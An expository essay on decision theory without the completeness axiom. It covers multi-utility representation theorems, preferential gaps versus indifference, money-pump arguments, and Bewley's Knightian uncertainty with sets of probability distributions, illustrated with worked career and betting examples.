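# Decision Theory Without Completeness: Agents With a Set of Utility Functions

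## What does completeness require, and why do some theorists drop it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard form, expected utility theory, describes an agent by a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Decision theorists derive these numbers from the agent's preferences, which they assume satisfy a few conditions, called axioms. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Since the 1960s, some economists and philosophers have worked out what remains of the theory without completeness. In the version covered here, a set of utility functions replaces the single function, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function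 in the set ranks the first option higher.

An option, in most of this literature, is a lottery: a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities. A ticket that yields a week in Rome with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise is a lottery, and so is a week in Rome for certain, since a sure outcome is a lottery with one outcome. To find the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Expected utility theory, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states it, holds that there is a function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

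Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X.

### The four axioms

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numbers of this kind meant anything. A person who takes tea when she could have had coffee shows that tea has greater utility for her. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the challenge as explaining how anyone could find out that tea has twice the utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an influential answer that uses choices between lotteries. The odds at which a person will give up a sure thing for a gamble indicate how strongly she feels about the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the probabilities in their theory are objective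 chances, not the agent's own degrees of belief.

Their construction works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it also finds X at least as good as Z. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that yields X with some probability and Z otherwise to one that yields Y with the same probability and Z otherwise. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

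Measuring the utility of an outcome ranked between two others requires completeness. Suppose an agent prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and we arbitrarily set the utility of tea at 1 and coffee at 0. We then offer the agent a choice between a sure cup of cocoa and a lottery that yields coffee with probability p and tea otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is 1 − p. The agent prefers the lottery when p is close to 0 and the cocoa when p is close to 1. Completeness guarantees that at every value of p in between, the agent either prefers one option or is indifferent. Continuity rules out a direct switch from one strict preference to the other, so the agent must be indifferent at some value of p. If that value is 0.4, the utility of cocoa is 0.6. Repeating this exercise for every other outcome gives a single utility function, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero and unit.

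In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. He used these three drinks to question whether there must be a break-even point. His drinker prefers the cocoa when the lottery is likely to result in coffee, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. As Gustafsson explains the example, there need not be an exact probability at which the preference switches. There may be a range of probabilities over which the drinker has no preference between the lottery and the cocoa. If that range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the drinker's preferences fit any utility for cocoa between 0.4 and 0.6 equally well.

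### Indifference and the preferential gap

If the drinker's preferences are transitive, he cannot be indifferent between the cocoa and every lottery in the range. He likes tea more than coffee, so he prefers a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of coffee to one with a 55 per cent chance. If he were indifferent between the cocoa and each of these lotteries, transitivity would require him to be indifferent between the lotteries as well.

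An agent can lack a preference between two options, X and Y, in two ways. It is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other, and it has a preferential gap if it finds neither at least as good as the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but not indifference, so a theory that drops completeness needs to account for both.

The definitions alone give the distinction between indifference and gaps little practical content, because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. Gustafsson points out that one could take an agent that satisfies expected utility theory, replace all its indifference with gaps, and get an agent no easier to exploit than before. The two differ in how they respond to small changes. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and a sweetening is a version that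 is certainly better. Gustafsson stipulates that an agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if every souring of either one would produce a preference, and has a gap if some souring would not. He then makes the substantive assumption that if a gap remains after some souring of one option, it also remains after some souring of the other. His reason is that a gap reflects perplexity about the comparison as a whole, which should not attach to only one of the options.

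Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, draw much the same distinction starting from strict preference. They count an agent as indifferent between two options when it prefers exactly the same options to each. Suppose an agent prefers neither of two options to the other. If it prefers a slightly improved version of the first to the first but not to the second, it has a preference gap between the original two rather than indifference.

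Two utility functions might represent the preferences of an agent choosing a career. The first gives more weight to income and security, and the second gives more weight to creative work.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A: a career in law | 10 | 4 |
| A−: the same career at slightly lower pay | 9 | 3 |
| B: a career as a poet | 4 | 10 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so the agent prefers A to A−. The first function ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A, so the agent has a gap between law and poetry. The gap remains after the cut in pay, because A− beats B by 9 to 4 on the first function and loses by 3 to 10 on the second. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, its preference for A over A− would commit it to preferring B to A−. The gap also remains if the poet's pay is cut slightly instead, since that career, with values of (3, 9), is still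 better than A on the second function and worse on the first. If the salary in law fell so far that the first function put the career below 4, both functions would rank poetry higher, and so would the agent. These verdicts only compare values within a column of the table, so they do not require a 10 on the first function to mean as much as a 10 on the second.

### The case against the axiom

It is not much disputed that people fail to rank everything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases in which a person can say neither which of two alternatives he prefers nor that they are equally desirable. Karni and Vierø quote this passage at the start of their paper and give the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments. The first should give her 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life, and the second 15 more years at 90 per cent.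 Multiplying years by quality favours the first, by 14 to 13.5, but this settles her choice only if she accepts the calculation as a measure of what she wants, and she may well not.

Some evidence also comes from a laboratory experiment, described by Karni and Vierø, in which Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes and varying chances of winning. For each lottery, the subjects could also choose an even mixture of the bet and the lottery. About half of them chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Choosing it over a range of lotteries is hard to reconcile with a single break-even point, and the refusal to pay suggests that these subjects did not particularly like the mixture itself. The behaviour is consistent with incomplete preferences, and Karni and Vierø claim no more than that. It is less direct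 evidence about conflicting values than the patient's dilemma, because the subjects were comparing a bet on an event of unknown probability with lotteries whose probabilities they knew. They may have hesitated because they were unsure how likely the event was.

This kind of evidence cannot settle whether an agent *ought* to have complete preferences. People also violate transitivity and independence, yet many theorists keep those axioms as standards of rationality. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and said that, unlike the others, he found it hard to accept even as a norm. Some comparisons involve hypothetical situations that the agent will never face, and others are too complex for it to form an honest judgement. It is not obvious why leaving such comparisons open would be irrational.

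Anyone who thinks preference is nothing more than choice has a simple argument for completeness. Bewley (2002) presents it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, then rejects the view of preference behind it. A person who chooses x over y either will or will not accept a small bribe to choose y instead. On that view, her answer reveals how she ranks the two, so they cannot be incomparable.

The career example suggests a flaw in this reply, since an agent can pick law and turn down a small bribe to become a poet without preferring law. The bribe sweetens B, perhaps to (5, 11), but the agent also has a gap between A and the sweetened B, so neither taking nor refusing the bribe goes against its preferences. Bewley objects that if whatever a person chooses is by definition what she prefers, then people always do what they want, even under threat of violence, and calling anyone rational becomes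 trivial. He proposes instead that a rational person does the best she can, using reason and all available information, to further her own interests and values. On this account, her preferences explain only some of her choices. He admits that we can then no longer predict every decision from a person's preferences, and that this indeterminacy may count as a defect in the theory. I think the reply from bribes fails to show that gaps are impossible, but it does show that a single choice will rarely reveal one.

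### Knight's distinction

Bewley took his title from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk from uncertainty. In Bewley's summary, an outcome is risky if its probability distribution is known and uncertain if the distribution is unknown. Knight thought uncertainty was very common in economic life, and he based a theory of profit on the idea that entrepreneurs take it on. The distinction has no interesting consequences for a Bayesian decision theorist, because a Bayesian agent always has some probabilities, if only subjective ones, and uses them to maximise expected gain. But Daniel Ellsberg's experiments in the early 1960s seemed to show that people dislike vague probabilities. Bewley accounted for Knightian uncertainty by dropping completeness, so that a set of probability distributions describes the agent's beliefs.

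The idea can also extend from the state of the world to the utility function. Karni and Vierø write that incomplete preferences under uncertainty have two sources: incomplete beliefs about how likely events are, and incomplete tastes, which leave the agent undecided about the right criterion for evaluating risky options. The agent with the two careers may know every fact about the world relevant to its choice, including the salaries and the odds of publication. It still has two standards for judging what it knows, and no probabilities for how far to trust each one. This goes further than Bewley, who left von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory unchanged wherever the probabilities are known.

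The agent assigns no probabilities to the two functions. This matters because ranking options by a weighted average, with any definite weights, whatever their source, would give the agent a single utility function and make its preferences complete again. Suppose it gave weight w to the first function and 1 − w to the second, and ranked careers by the weighted average. A would score 4 + 6w, A− would score 3 + 6w, and B would score 10 − 6w. A and B tie at 7 when w is 1/2, but A− then scores 6, so the agent prefers B to A−. A− and B tie when w is 7/12, but the agent then prefers A to B. No value of w leaves the agent without a preference in both comparisons.

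### What is at stake

Gaps in an agent's preferences would be a problem if they led it to act against the preferences it does have. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers it B in exchange. It does not prefer A to B, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A− for B, and it may accept that too. It now has the lower-paid career in law, although it prefers the better-paid one it could have kept. Such a sequence of trades is called a money pump, and Gustafsson uses one to argue that rationality requires completeness.

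Bewley argues that incompleteness is not a fault in itself. It limits which choices we can call rational or irrational, because an agent cannot fail at an objective it does not have. That seems right about a single choice between law and poetry, but it does not cover the two exchanges taken together, because the agent does have a preference between where it began and where it ended. Bewley responds by also assuming that an agent leaves its current plan only for one it prefers. He grants that this assumption is consistent with rationality but not required by it. The dispute is therefore over whether an agent without a single utility function can avoid ever choosing against its own interests, and if so, what rule it would have to follow.

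## How can a set of utility functions represent an agent?

The simplest way to represent an agent's preferences is with a single utility function, and Aumann showed in 1962 that this partly works without completeness. If the preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a utility function that gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q whenever the agent prefers p to q, and gives the two the same expected utility whenever the agent is indifferent. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an Aumann utility. Its main merit is that an agent who maximises it never picks one lottery while preferring another on offer, because the preferred lottery would have had a higher expected utility.

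### What one function leaves out

The result works in only one direction, because we cannot recover the preferences from the function. Consider again the agent who prefers law (A) to law at slightly lower pay (A−) and has a gap between each of them and poetry (B). Suppose its two utility functions are u₁, which assigns 10 to A, 9 to A− and 4 to B, and u₂, which assigns 4 to A, 3 to A− and 10 to B.

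For these three sure outcomes, an Aumann utility only has to put A above A−, so u₁, u₂ and their average (7, 6 and 7) all qualify. Someone who saw only u₁ would conclude that the agent prefers both law careers to poetry, and someone who saw only u₂ would conclude that it prefers poetry to both. Every single function, including the average, implies a preference that the agent lacks, because any three numbers that put A above A− must also put B above A− or below A.

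An Aumann utility alone is not enough to predict an agent's behaviour. For example, u₁ is an Aumann utility both for an agent with these gaps, which may choose either option from a menu of A− and B, and for an agent that maximises u₁, which always chooses A−. A single function also does not capture what Evren describes as the best-known effects of indecision, which are that people's choices are somewhat random and that they might choose any of several options in a given situation.

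Aumann corrected another theorem in his paper two years later. It was false as stated, but it is true if a finite number of linear functions defines the agent's preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The theorem on which most later work builds is also about preferences that several functions jointly define.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004) gives conditions under which a set of utility functions fully captures an agent's preferences. When the number of outcomes is finite, the theorem places four conditions on the relation "at least as good as", including reflexivity, transitivity and independence. Reflexivity, the only part of completeness that is kept, requires every lottery to be at least as good as itself. Transitivity is unchanged. Independence requires that p is at least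 as good as q exactly when, for any third lottery r, a mixture of p and r is at least as good as the same mixture of q and r.

The remaining condition is a slightly stronger form of continuity. If one mixture of lotteries is at least as good as another at each of a sequence of probabilities that approach a limit, it must also be at least as good at the limit. Formally, for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the set of numbers α between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as αr + (1 − α)s must be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points (Leonetti 2022, *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*).

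An agent satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q ⟺ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. The agent prefers p to q when p does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. It is indifferent when the two lotteries do equally well on every function. If one function puts p higher and another puts q higher, the agent has a gap, or, in the words of *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), it reserves judgment. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes the theorem as a refinement of Aumann's result, with a rule of unanimity among several functions.

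The theorem is an equivalence, so any set of utility functions generates preferences that satisfy all four conditions. Anyone who objects to how such an agent treats gambles must therefore reject at least one of the conditions. Lederman (2023) rejects independence in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

### From preferences to utility functions

The proof treats preferences as directions in space. Each lottery is a list of probabilities for the outcomes A, A−, and B, in that order. Getting A for certain is (1, 0, 0), and getting A− for certain is (0, 1, 0). Their difference, (1, −1, 0), represents a shift of probability from A− to A. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the law career or becomes a poet, the lottery is (½, 0, ½) when the law career is A and (0, ½, ½) when it is A−. The difference between these lotteries is (½, −½, 0), which points in the same direction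 as (1, −1, 0) and is half as long.

Independence requires the agent to rank the two coin tosses the same way as the two law careers. Leonetti shows that, in general, removing what two lotteries have in common and rescaling what is left doesn't change their ranking. Whether p is at least as good as q therefore depends only on the direction of p − q.

The next step is to collect every direction p − q for which p is at least as good as q, along with all its positive multiples. These directions form a cone. The cone is convex because adding two of its directions gives another. To see why, suppose that p is at least as good as q, and r is at least as good as s. By independence, an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as an even mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. By transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last, and their difference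 is half of (p − q) + (r − s). Continuity ensures that the cone contains its boundary.

The utility functions come from a standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem. For any closed convex cone and any direction outside it, there is a flat surface through the cone's tip with the whole cone on one side, possibly touching the surface, and the outside direction strictly on the other. A list of numbers, one for each outcome, describes any such surface. Multiplying each entry of a direction by the corresponding number and adding the results gives a sum whose sign shows which side the direction is on.

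A list with one number for each outcome is also a utility function, and its total for p − q is the expected utility of p minus that of q. So whenever the agent does not find p at least as good as q, some utility function respects every ranking the agent does make but gives p a lower expected utility than q. The set U consists of all the functions that respect those rankings. In the career example, the direction from A− to B is (0, −1, 1). Its total is −9 + 4 = −5 on u₁ and −3 + 10 = 7 on u₂. Because these totals have opposite signs, neither this direction nor its opposite lies in the cone, and the agent has a gap between A− and B.

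If the agent's preferences were complete, so that it could compare any two lotteries, every direction or its opposite would lie in the cone. Unless the agent were indifferent between everything, the cone would fill exactly half the space, and only one flat surface would fit against it. That surface corresponds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility function. When the agent can't compare some lotteries, the cone is narrower, so the surface can tilt without cutting into it, and each tilt gives another utility function.

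Leonetti observes that several later theorems rely on this same strategy, and that the technical difficulty is showing that the cone is closed. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* uses what its abstract calls a "constructive" approach instead of convex analysis.

Closure becomes an obstacle when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues proved their theorem for compact metric spaces of outcomes, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars, using continuous utility functions. They left open whether a similar theorem holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from a set of any size. Leonetti showed that it does if the outcomes can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. For every larger set of outcomes, some preferences satisfy the axioms under his notion of continuity, but no set of utility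 functions represents them. This limits the mathematics more than the philosophical debate, where the examples rarely need more than a handful of outcomes.

Continuity also explains why the utilities are ordinary numbers. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out that representing preferences by a set of functions does not, in general, require the functions' values to be ordinary numbers. An agent that values any chance of saving a life over any amount of money violates continuity, but a pair of numbers, with lives compared before money, could still describe its values.

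### Which sets represent the same agent?

Many different sets can represent the same agent. The agent's preferences stay the same if we multiply a function in U by any positive number, add a constant to it, or include in U any weighted average of functions already there. We can also add limits of functions obtained in these ways. Leonetti's uniqueness result implies that adding any other function changes the preferences.

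To compare sets, it helps to put every function on the same scale. Evren does this by choosing two lotteries, one of which the agent prefers to the other, and having every function assign 1 to the better lottery and 0 to the worse. If we choose A and A−, only the utility of B can vary between functions. The table applies this scale to u₁, u₂ and three other functions that we might add to the set.

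| Function | A | A− | B | B when A = 1 and A− = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| u₂ | 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Average of u₁ and u₂ | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| v | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| w | 10 | 9 | 2 | −7 |

One unit on this scale is the value of avoiding the pay cut. Poetry is six pay cuts worse than the better-paid law career on u₁ and six better on u₂. Any function that assigns B a value between −5 and 7 is a weighted average of these two, up to a change of scale, so adding it to the set has no effect.

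For example, adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The average ties A with B, but the agent does not become indifferent between them, since u₁ still puts A higher and u₂ still puts B higher. The average also cannot remove a preference, because if one lottery does at least as well as another on both u₁ and u₂, it does at least as well on their average. Adding v changes nothing either, because v also lies between u₁ and u₂ on the common scale, even though it looks unlike both.

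By contrast, adding w does remove preferences, even though w ranks the three careers in the same order as u₁. On u₁, poetry is worse than law by six times the loss from the pay cut, while on w it is worse by eight times that loss. Suppose the agent can have A− for certain or take a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of A and a 15 per cent chance of B. The gamble is worth 9.1 on u₁, against 9 for A−, and 4.9 on u₂, against 3, so the agent originally prefers the gamble. On w, however, the gamble is worth only 8.8, against 9 for A−, so adding w creates a gap. More generally, the agent originally prefers such gambles to A− whenever the chance of ending up a poet is below one in six. With w in the set, the chance must be below one in eight.

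So there is no fact about how many utility functions the agent has. Evren shows that, for a fixed scale, there is a largest and a smallest set that represent the agent's strict preferences. In this example, the largest contains every function that places B between −5 and 7, and the smallest contains only the two that place B at −5 and at 7. The agent's preferences determine this range, and a theorist may describe it by its endpoints or by everything in it.

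### Why the functions have no probabilities

Neither the axioms nor the theorem includes probabilities over the functions in U, and the uniqueness result explains why none could be recovered from the agent's preferences. For example, if each function has a probability of one half, A and B have the same average utility, 7. Multiplying every value of u₂ by ten gives 40 for A, 30 for A− and 100 for B. The new pair of functions represents exactly the same preferences, but the averages are now 25, 19.5 and 52, so poetry has by far the highest average.

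Probabilities over the functions would settle such comparisons only if there were also a fact about how a unit of u₁ compares with a unit of u₂. Using Evren's scale for both functions does not establish such a fact, because the choice of the two reference lotteries is arbitrary. If we assign the value 1 to the gamble with a 15 per cent chance of poetry, instead of to A, and keep A− at 0, then with equal weights A's average utility is far higher than B's.

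Evren shows that every function in the closed convex hull of a compact set of functions (the set together with all its weighted averages and their limits) is an average of the original functions, weighted by some probability distribution. Each distribution gives one more function that could be included in the set without changing the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if the ranking holds under every distribution, and its preferences don't identify any one distribution as the agent's own.

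### Preference as unanimity

The theorem has the same structure as the Pareto rule, under which a group prefers p to q if every member finds p at least as good and some member finds it better. If each function in U represents a person with complete preferences, the agent's preferences are those of a group of these people that follows the rule. Any one member can block a preference, so adding members can only remove rankings.

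A set of utility functions literally describes some decision-makers. Hill (2016) notes in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* that a group's preferences may naturally be incomplete. Leonetti gives the examples of environmental policy and healthcare, where economists commonly rank alternatives by the Pareto rule. He also mentions a single person buying a car, who must weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, each individual has a set of utility functions, and so does the social planner who decides on their behalf.

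The comparison with a group has limits. A real committee has definite members, and the number on each side often matters. Here, a group of a hundred people with utility function u₁ and one person with u₂ has the same preferences as a group with one of each. The comparison also covers only the form of the preferences, not how such a committee would act over time.

Unanimity depends on transitivity and continuity as well as independence. Leonetti, following work by Hara, Ok and Riella, describes agents whose preferences need only satisfy reflexivity and independence. Such an agent can be represented by a family of coalitions, each of which is a set of utility functions. The agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when every coalition contains a function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If each coalition has a single member, this is the unanimity rule. If there are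 three functions and every pair forms a coalition, it is majority rule, because p is at least as good as q when at least two of the three functions rank it so. But if the three functions rank options in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so transitivity rules out this kind of agent.

### Weak and strict preference

Dubra and colleagues start from weak preference, the relation "at least as good as", and derive strict preference from it. Other theorists start from strict preference. The careers considered so far come out the same either way, but the two approaches diverge when one function ties two options and another does not. Suppose that D is a career in law with the same pay and security as A and a little more time for writing, worth 10 on u₁ and 5 on u₂. According to Dubra and colleagues, the agent prefers D to A, because D is equally good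 on u₁ and better on u₂. Evren proves a parallel theorem for strict preference, in which

p is preferred to q ⟺ E_p[u] > E_q[u] for every u in U.

On this version the agent does not prefer D to A, because they tie on u₁. It has a gap between them.

The two theorems also need different continuity axioms. Dubra and colleagues require weak preferences to hold in the limit. Evren requires strict preferences to hold under small changes, so an agent who prefers p to q also prefers any lottery close enough to p over q. An agent with u₁ and u₂ cannot meet both requirements. In Dubra and colleagues' version, the agent prefers D to A. But if we mix D with even a tiny chance of A−, the mixture is worth slightly less than 10 on u₁, so the agent no longer prefers it to A.

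Now suppose we mix D with some chance of a career better than all the others on both functions. On either version, the agent prefers this mixture to A for any chance above zero. As the chance shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches D. On Evren's version there is a gap between D and A, so the preference does not hold in the limit.

The economist David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that this conflict is general. If an agent has at least one strict preference, and its preferences over lotteries are continuous in both senses, they must be complete. Karni and Vierø report that Karni later traced this result to the way theorists define one kind of preference, strict or weak, in terms of the other. Karni and Vierø start from strict preference, which they think has a clearer meaning for choice. They say that an agent weakly prefers p to q if, whenever it strictly prefers some lottery to p, it also strictly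 prefers that lottery to q. With this definition, preferences can be continuous in both senses and still be incomplete. The agent in the example then weakly prefers D to A but not A to D, yet it does not strictly prefer D to A. Evren asks which of the two relations is supposed to guide the agent's choices.

The version of Dubra and colleagues seems preferable as an account of how an agent should choose, since D is better than A by one of the agent's standards and no worse by the other. Evren grants that ignoring such improvements is a normative disadvantage of his approach, which he defends mainly as an analytical tool. Every function in his set is an Aumann utility, so an agent that maximises any one of them chooses an option to which it prefers no other. This is not true of u₁ on the version of Dubra and colleagues, because an agent choosing between A and D by u₁ alone might pick A, although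 it prefers D. Evren therefore thinks of his functions as different selves, any of which might guide the agent, and of Dubra and colleagues' functions as members of a coalition.

Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, brought the two approaches closer by showing that Aumann utilities alone can represent the preferences that Dubra and colleagues described. In the career example, we can replace u₁ and u₂ with all their weighted averages that give positive weight to both. They all rank D above A, and the agent's other preferences stay the same. The new set contains utilities arbitrarily close to u₁ and u₂, but not u₁ or u₂ themselves. Some omission of this kind is unavoidable, because Evren proved that a compact set of Aumann utilities can represent weak preferences in this way only if those preferences are complete or the agent has no strict preferences.

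## Does the uncertainty concern beliefs, values or both?

The multi-utility theorem is about lotteries, so it describes an agent that knows the probability of every outcome. An agent can also have preferential gaps because it does not know how likely something is. Suppose an agent cares only about money, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the government wins the next election. The agent has no doubts about what a dollar is worth, but if it cannot settle on a probability of the government winning, it may have no preference between the ticket and 40 cents.

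Bewley designed his Knightian decision theory, which circulated from 1986 and appeared in a journal in 2002, for agents whose uncertainty concerns beliefs but not values. His theorems have the same form as the multi-utility theorem, but use a set of probability distributions and a single utility function.

### A set of probabilities

Bewley used a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. It has a finite list of states, exactly one of which is true, and the agent may not know which. An option, called an act, specifies what the agent receives in each state.

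In Theorem 1, acts pay out directly in units of utility. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive and continuous and must satisfy independence. The agent must also prefer one act to another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. Some events, such as the toss of a fair coin, may have known probabilities, and the agent must value bets on these accordingly. Bewley does not assume completeness. He proves that there is then a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions over the states such that, for all acts x and y,

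x is preferred to y ⟺ E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

Every distribution in Π gives each state positive probability and agrees with any known probabilities. The agent's preferences are complete exactly when Π has only one member.

In Theorem 2, an act yields a lottery over outcomes in each state, so the utility function has to come from the agent's preferences too. With three further assumptions, there is a single utility function u and a set Π such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

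Σ π(s) · E_f(s)[u] > Σ π(s) · E_g(s)[u] for every π in Π,

where the sums run over all states s, and f(s) is the lottery that f yields in state s.

The proof uses the geometry of the multi-utility theorem, except that the list of numbers describing each flat surface has one entry per state instead of one per outcome. Because the agent prefers more utility to less, none of these numbers is negative, and scaling them to add up to 1 makes them probabilities. Bewley credited Aumann and several statisticians with the essentials of these theorems. He saw his own contribution as the emphasis on inertia, the assumption that an agent leaves its current plan only for one it prefers.

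### Buying and selling prices

Suppose the government wins in state 1 and loses in state 2, and Π contains every probability of state 1 from 0.3 to 0.5. A ticket pays $1 if the government wins, and for such small sums we can treat utility as proportional to money. Buying the ticket for c dollars has an expected gain of π − c, where π is the probability of state 1. This is positive for every π in the range only if the price is below $0.30, so the agent prefers to buy only below that price. Selling the ticket has an expected gain of c − π, so the agent prefers to sell only above $0.50. At any price from $0.30 to $0.50, the agent has no preference between trading and not trading. An agent with a single probability of 0.4 would buy at any price below $0.40 and sell at any price above it.

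Bewley calls the ends of the range the lower and upper probabilities of the state. The agent is also cautious about bets that combine gains and losses, such as one that pays $2 if the government wins and loses $1 otherwise. An agent with a single probability of 0.4 expects to gain 20 cents and accepts. The agent with the range does not prefer to accept, because at a probability of 0.3 the bet has an expected loss of 10 cents. If the prize rises to $3, the agent prefers to accept, because the bet has an expected gain even at 0.3.

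This caution was part of the theory's appeal to Bewley. If two people have definite probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41 for the same event, they would both like to bet with each other at some price. Yet people often disagree and seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. Suppose a second agent's probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.6. It prefers to buy the ticket only below $0.40, and the first agent prefers to sell only above $0.50, so they do not trade. If the second agent's range were 0.6 to 0.7, they would trade, because both would gain at a price such as $0.55.

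The upper and lower probabilities fully determine the agent's preferences when there are two states, but may not when there are more. For example, an agent might have a wide range of probabilities for each of two of the states, while every distribution in Π makes the first more likely than the second. It then prefers a bet on the first to the same bet on the second, and the two ranges alone would not reveal this.

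The experimental evidence that Bewley discusses is mixed. He cites work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tends to confirm a gap between buying and selling prices for insurance against events of vague probability, but he notes that there are other explanations for it. Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict Bewley's theory, because the theory doesn't determine what the subjects would choose. The results fit better with maximin preferences, which are complete and rank each act by its lowest expected utility across the set.

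### Complete preferences wherever probabilities are known

Theorem 2 depends on Assumption 8, which rules out the agent who is torn between law and poetry. The assumption requires the agent's preferences to be complete once it knows the true state. An act then amounts to a lottery with known probabilities, so the agent must be able to rank any two such lotteries, including any two sure outcomes. In effect, learning the state would close every gap in its preferences. This is true of the election ticket, which is worth either a dollar or nothing once the result is known, but the agent torn between law and poetry would still be unable to rank the two careers, whatever the result.

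Bewley gives up completeness in general but keeps the other standard assumptions. He argues that when probabilities are known and an agent plays the same lottery many times, the average payoff approaches the expected value, so it would be foolish to violate them. This is a good reason for an agent who already knows what each outcome is worth. But repetition doesn't help an agent who has no common measure for careers in law and poetry, because the agent would learn how often it ended up in each career and still couldn't rank them.

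The idea of Knightian uncertainty over a utility function extends Bewley's theory. An online forum comment that cites his paper for this idea conflates the two. They are closely analogous, because each theorem requires agreement across a set, but an agent with several utility functions violates one of Bewley's assumptions. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty but notes that an investor may have both.

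### Indecisive beliefs and indecisive tastes

Economists usually call the two sources of incompleteness indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, studied both in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. Bewley's model captures indecisive beliefs, and what they call the single-prior expected multi-utility model captures indecisive tastes. In the second model, the agent has one probability distribution μ and a set U of utility functions, and finds f at least as good as g exactly when f's expected utility under μ is at least as high for every u in U. They gave axioms for this model and showed that, given independence and continuity, a partial completeness property jointly characterises the two models. An agent whose preferences satisfy this property may be indecisive in its beliefs or its tastes, but not in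 both.

Partial completeness is the right kind of condition because each type of agent can still make some comparisons. An agent with indecisive beliefs can rank all lotteries with known probabilities, since it has only one utility function. An agent with indecisive tastes can't do this, but it can rank any two bets that offer the same two prizes, provided all its utility functions agree on which prize is better.

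For example, suppose an agent gives the government a 40 per cent chance of winning, and has the two utility functions from the career example. Both rank law (A) above law at slightly lower pay (A−), so the agent prefers "A if the government wins, otherwise A−" to a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of A and a 65 per cent chance of A−. If its probabilities for the government winning ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 instead, it would have a gap between these two options. An agent that is indecisive in both beliefs and values fails both tests, because it leaves some lotteries unranked, and also some bets on a given pair of prizes.

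Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, interpret their experiment with bets and mixtures as evidence of indecisive beliefs, as in Bewley's model. Karni and Vierø propose measuring the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately.

### When both are uncertain

An agent may be unsure both how likely the government is to win and how much the agent values what it would receive. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gave two sets of axioms for such agents, starting from strict preference. An earlier version, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, obtained both Bewley's model and the model with one probability distribution as special cases. *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) characterised the same models starting from weak preference.

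Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes two ways to combine uncertain beliefs with uncertain values. The first uses a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and requires agreement across every combination. An agent with three distributions and two utility functions then has six combinations to check. The second uses a set of probability–utility pairs, in which each distribution comes with a particular utility function. The agent prefers f to g when f has the higher expected utility under every pair.

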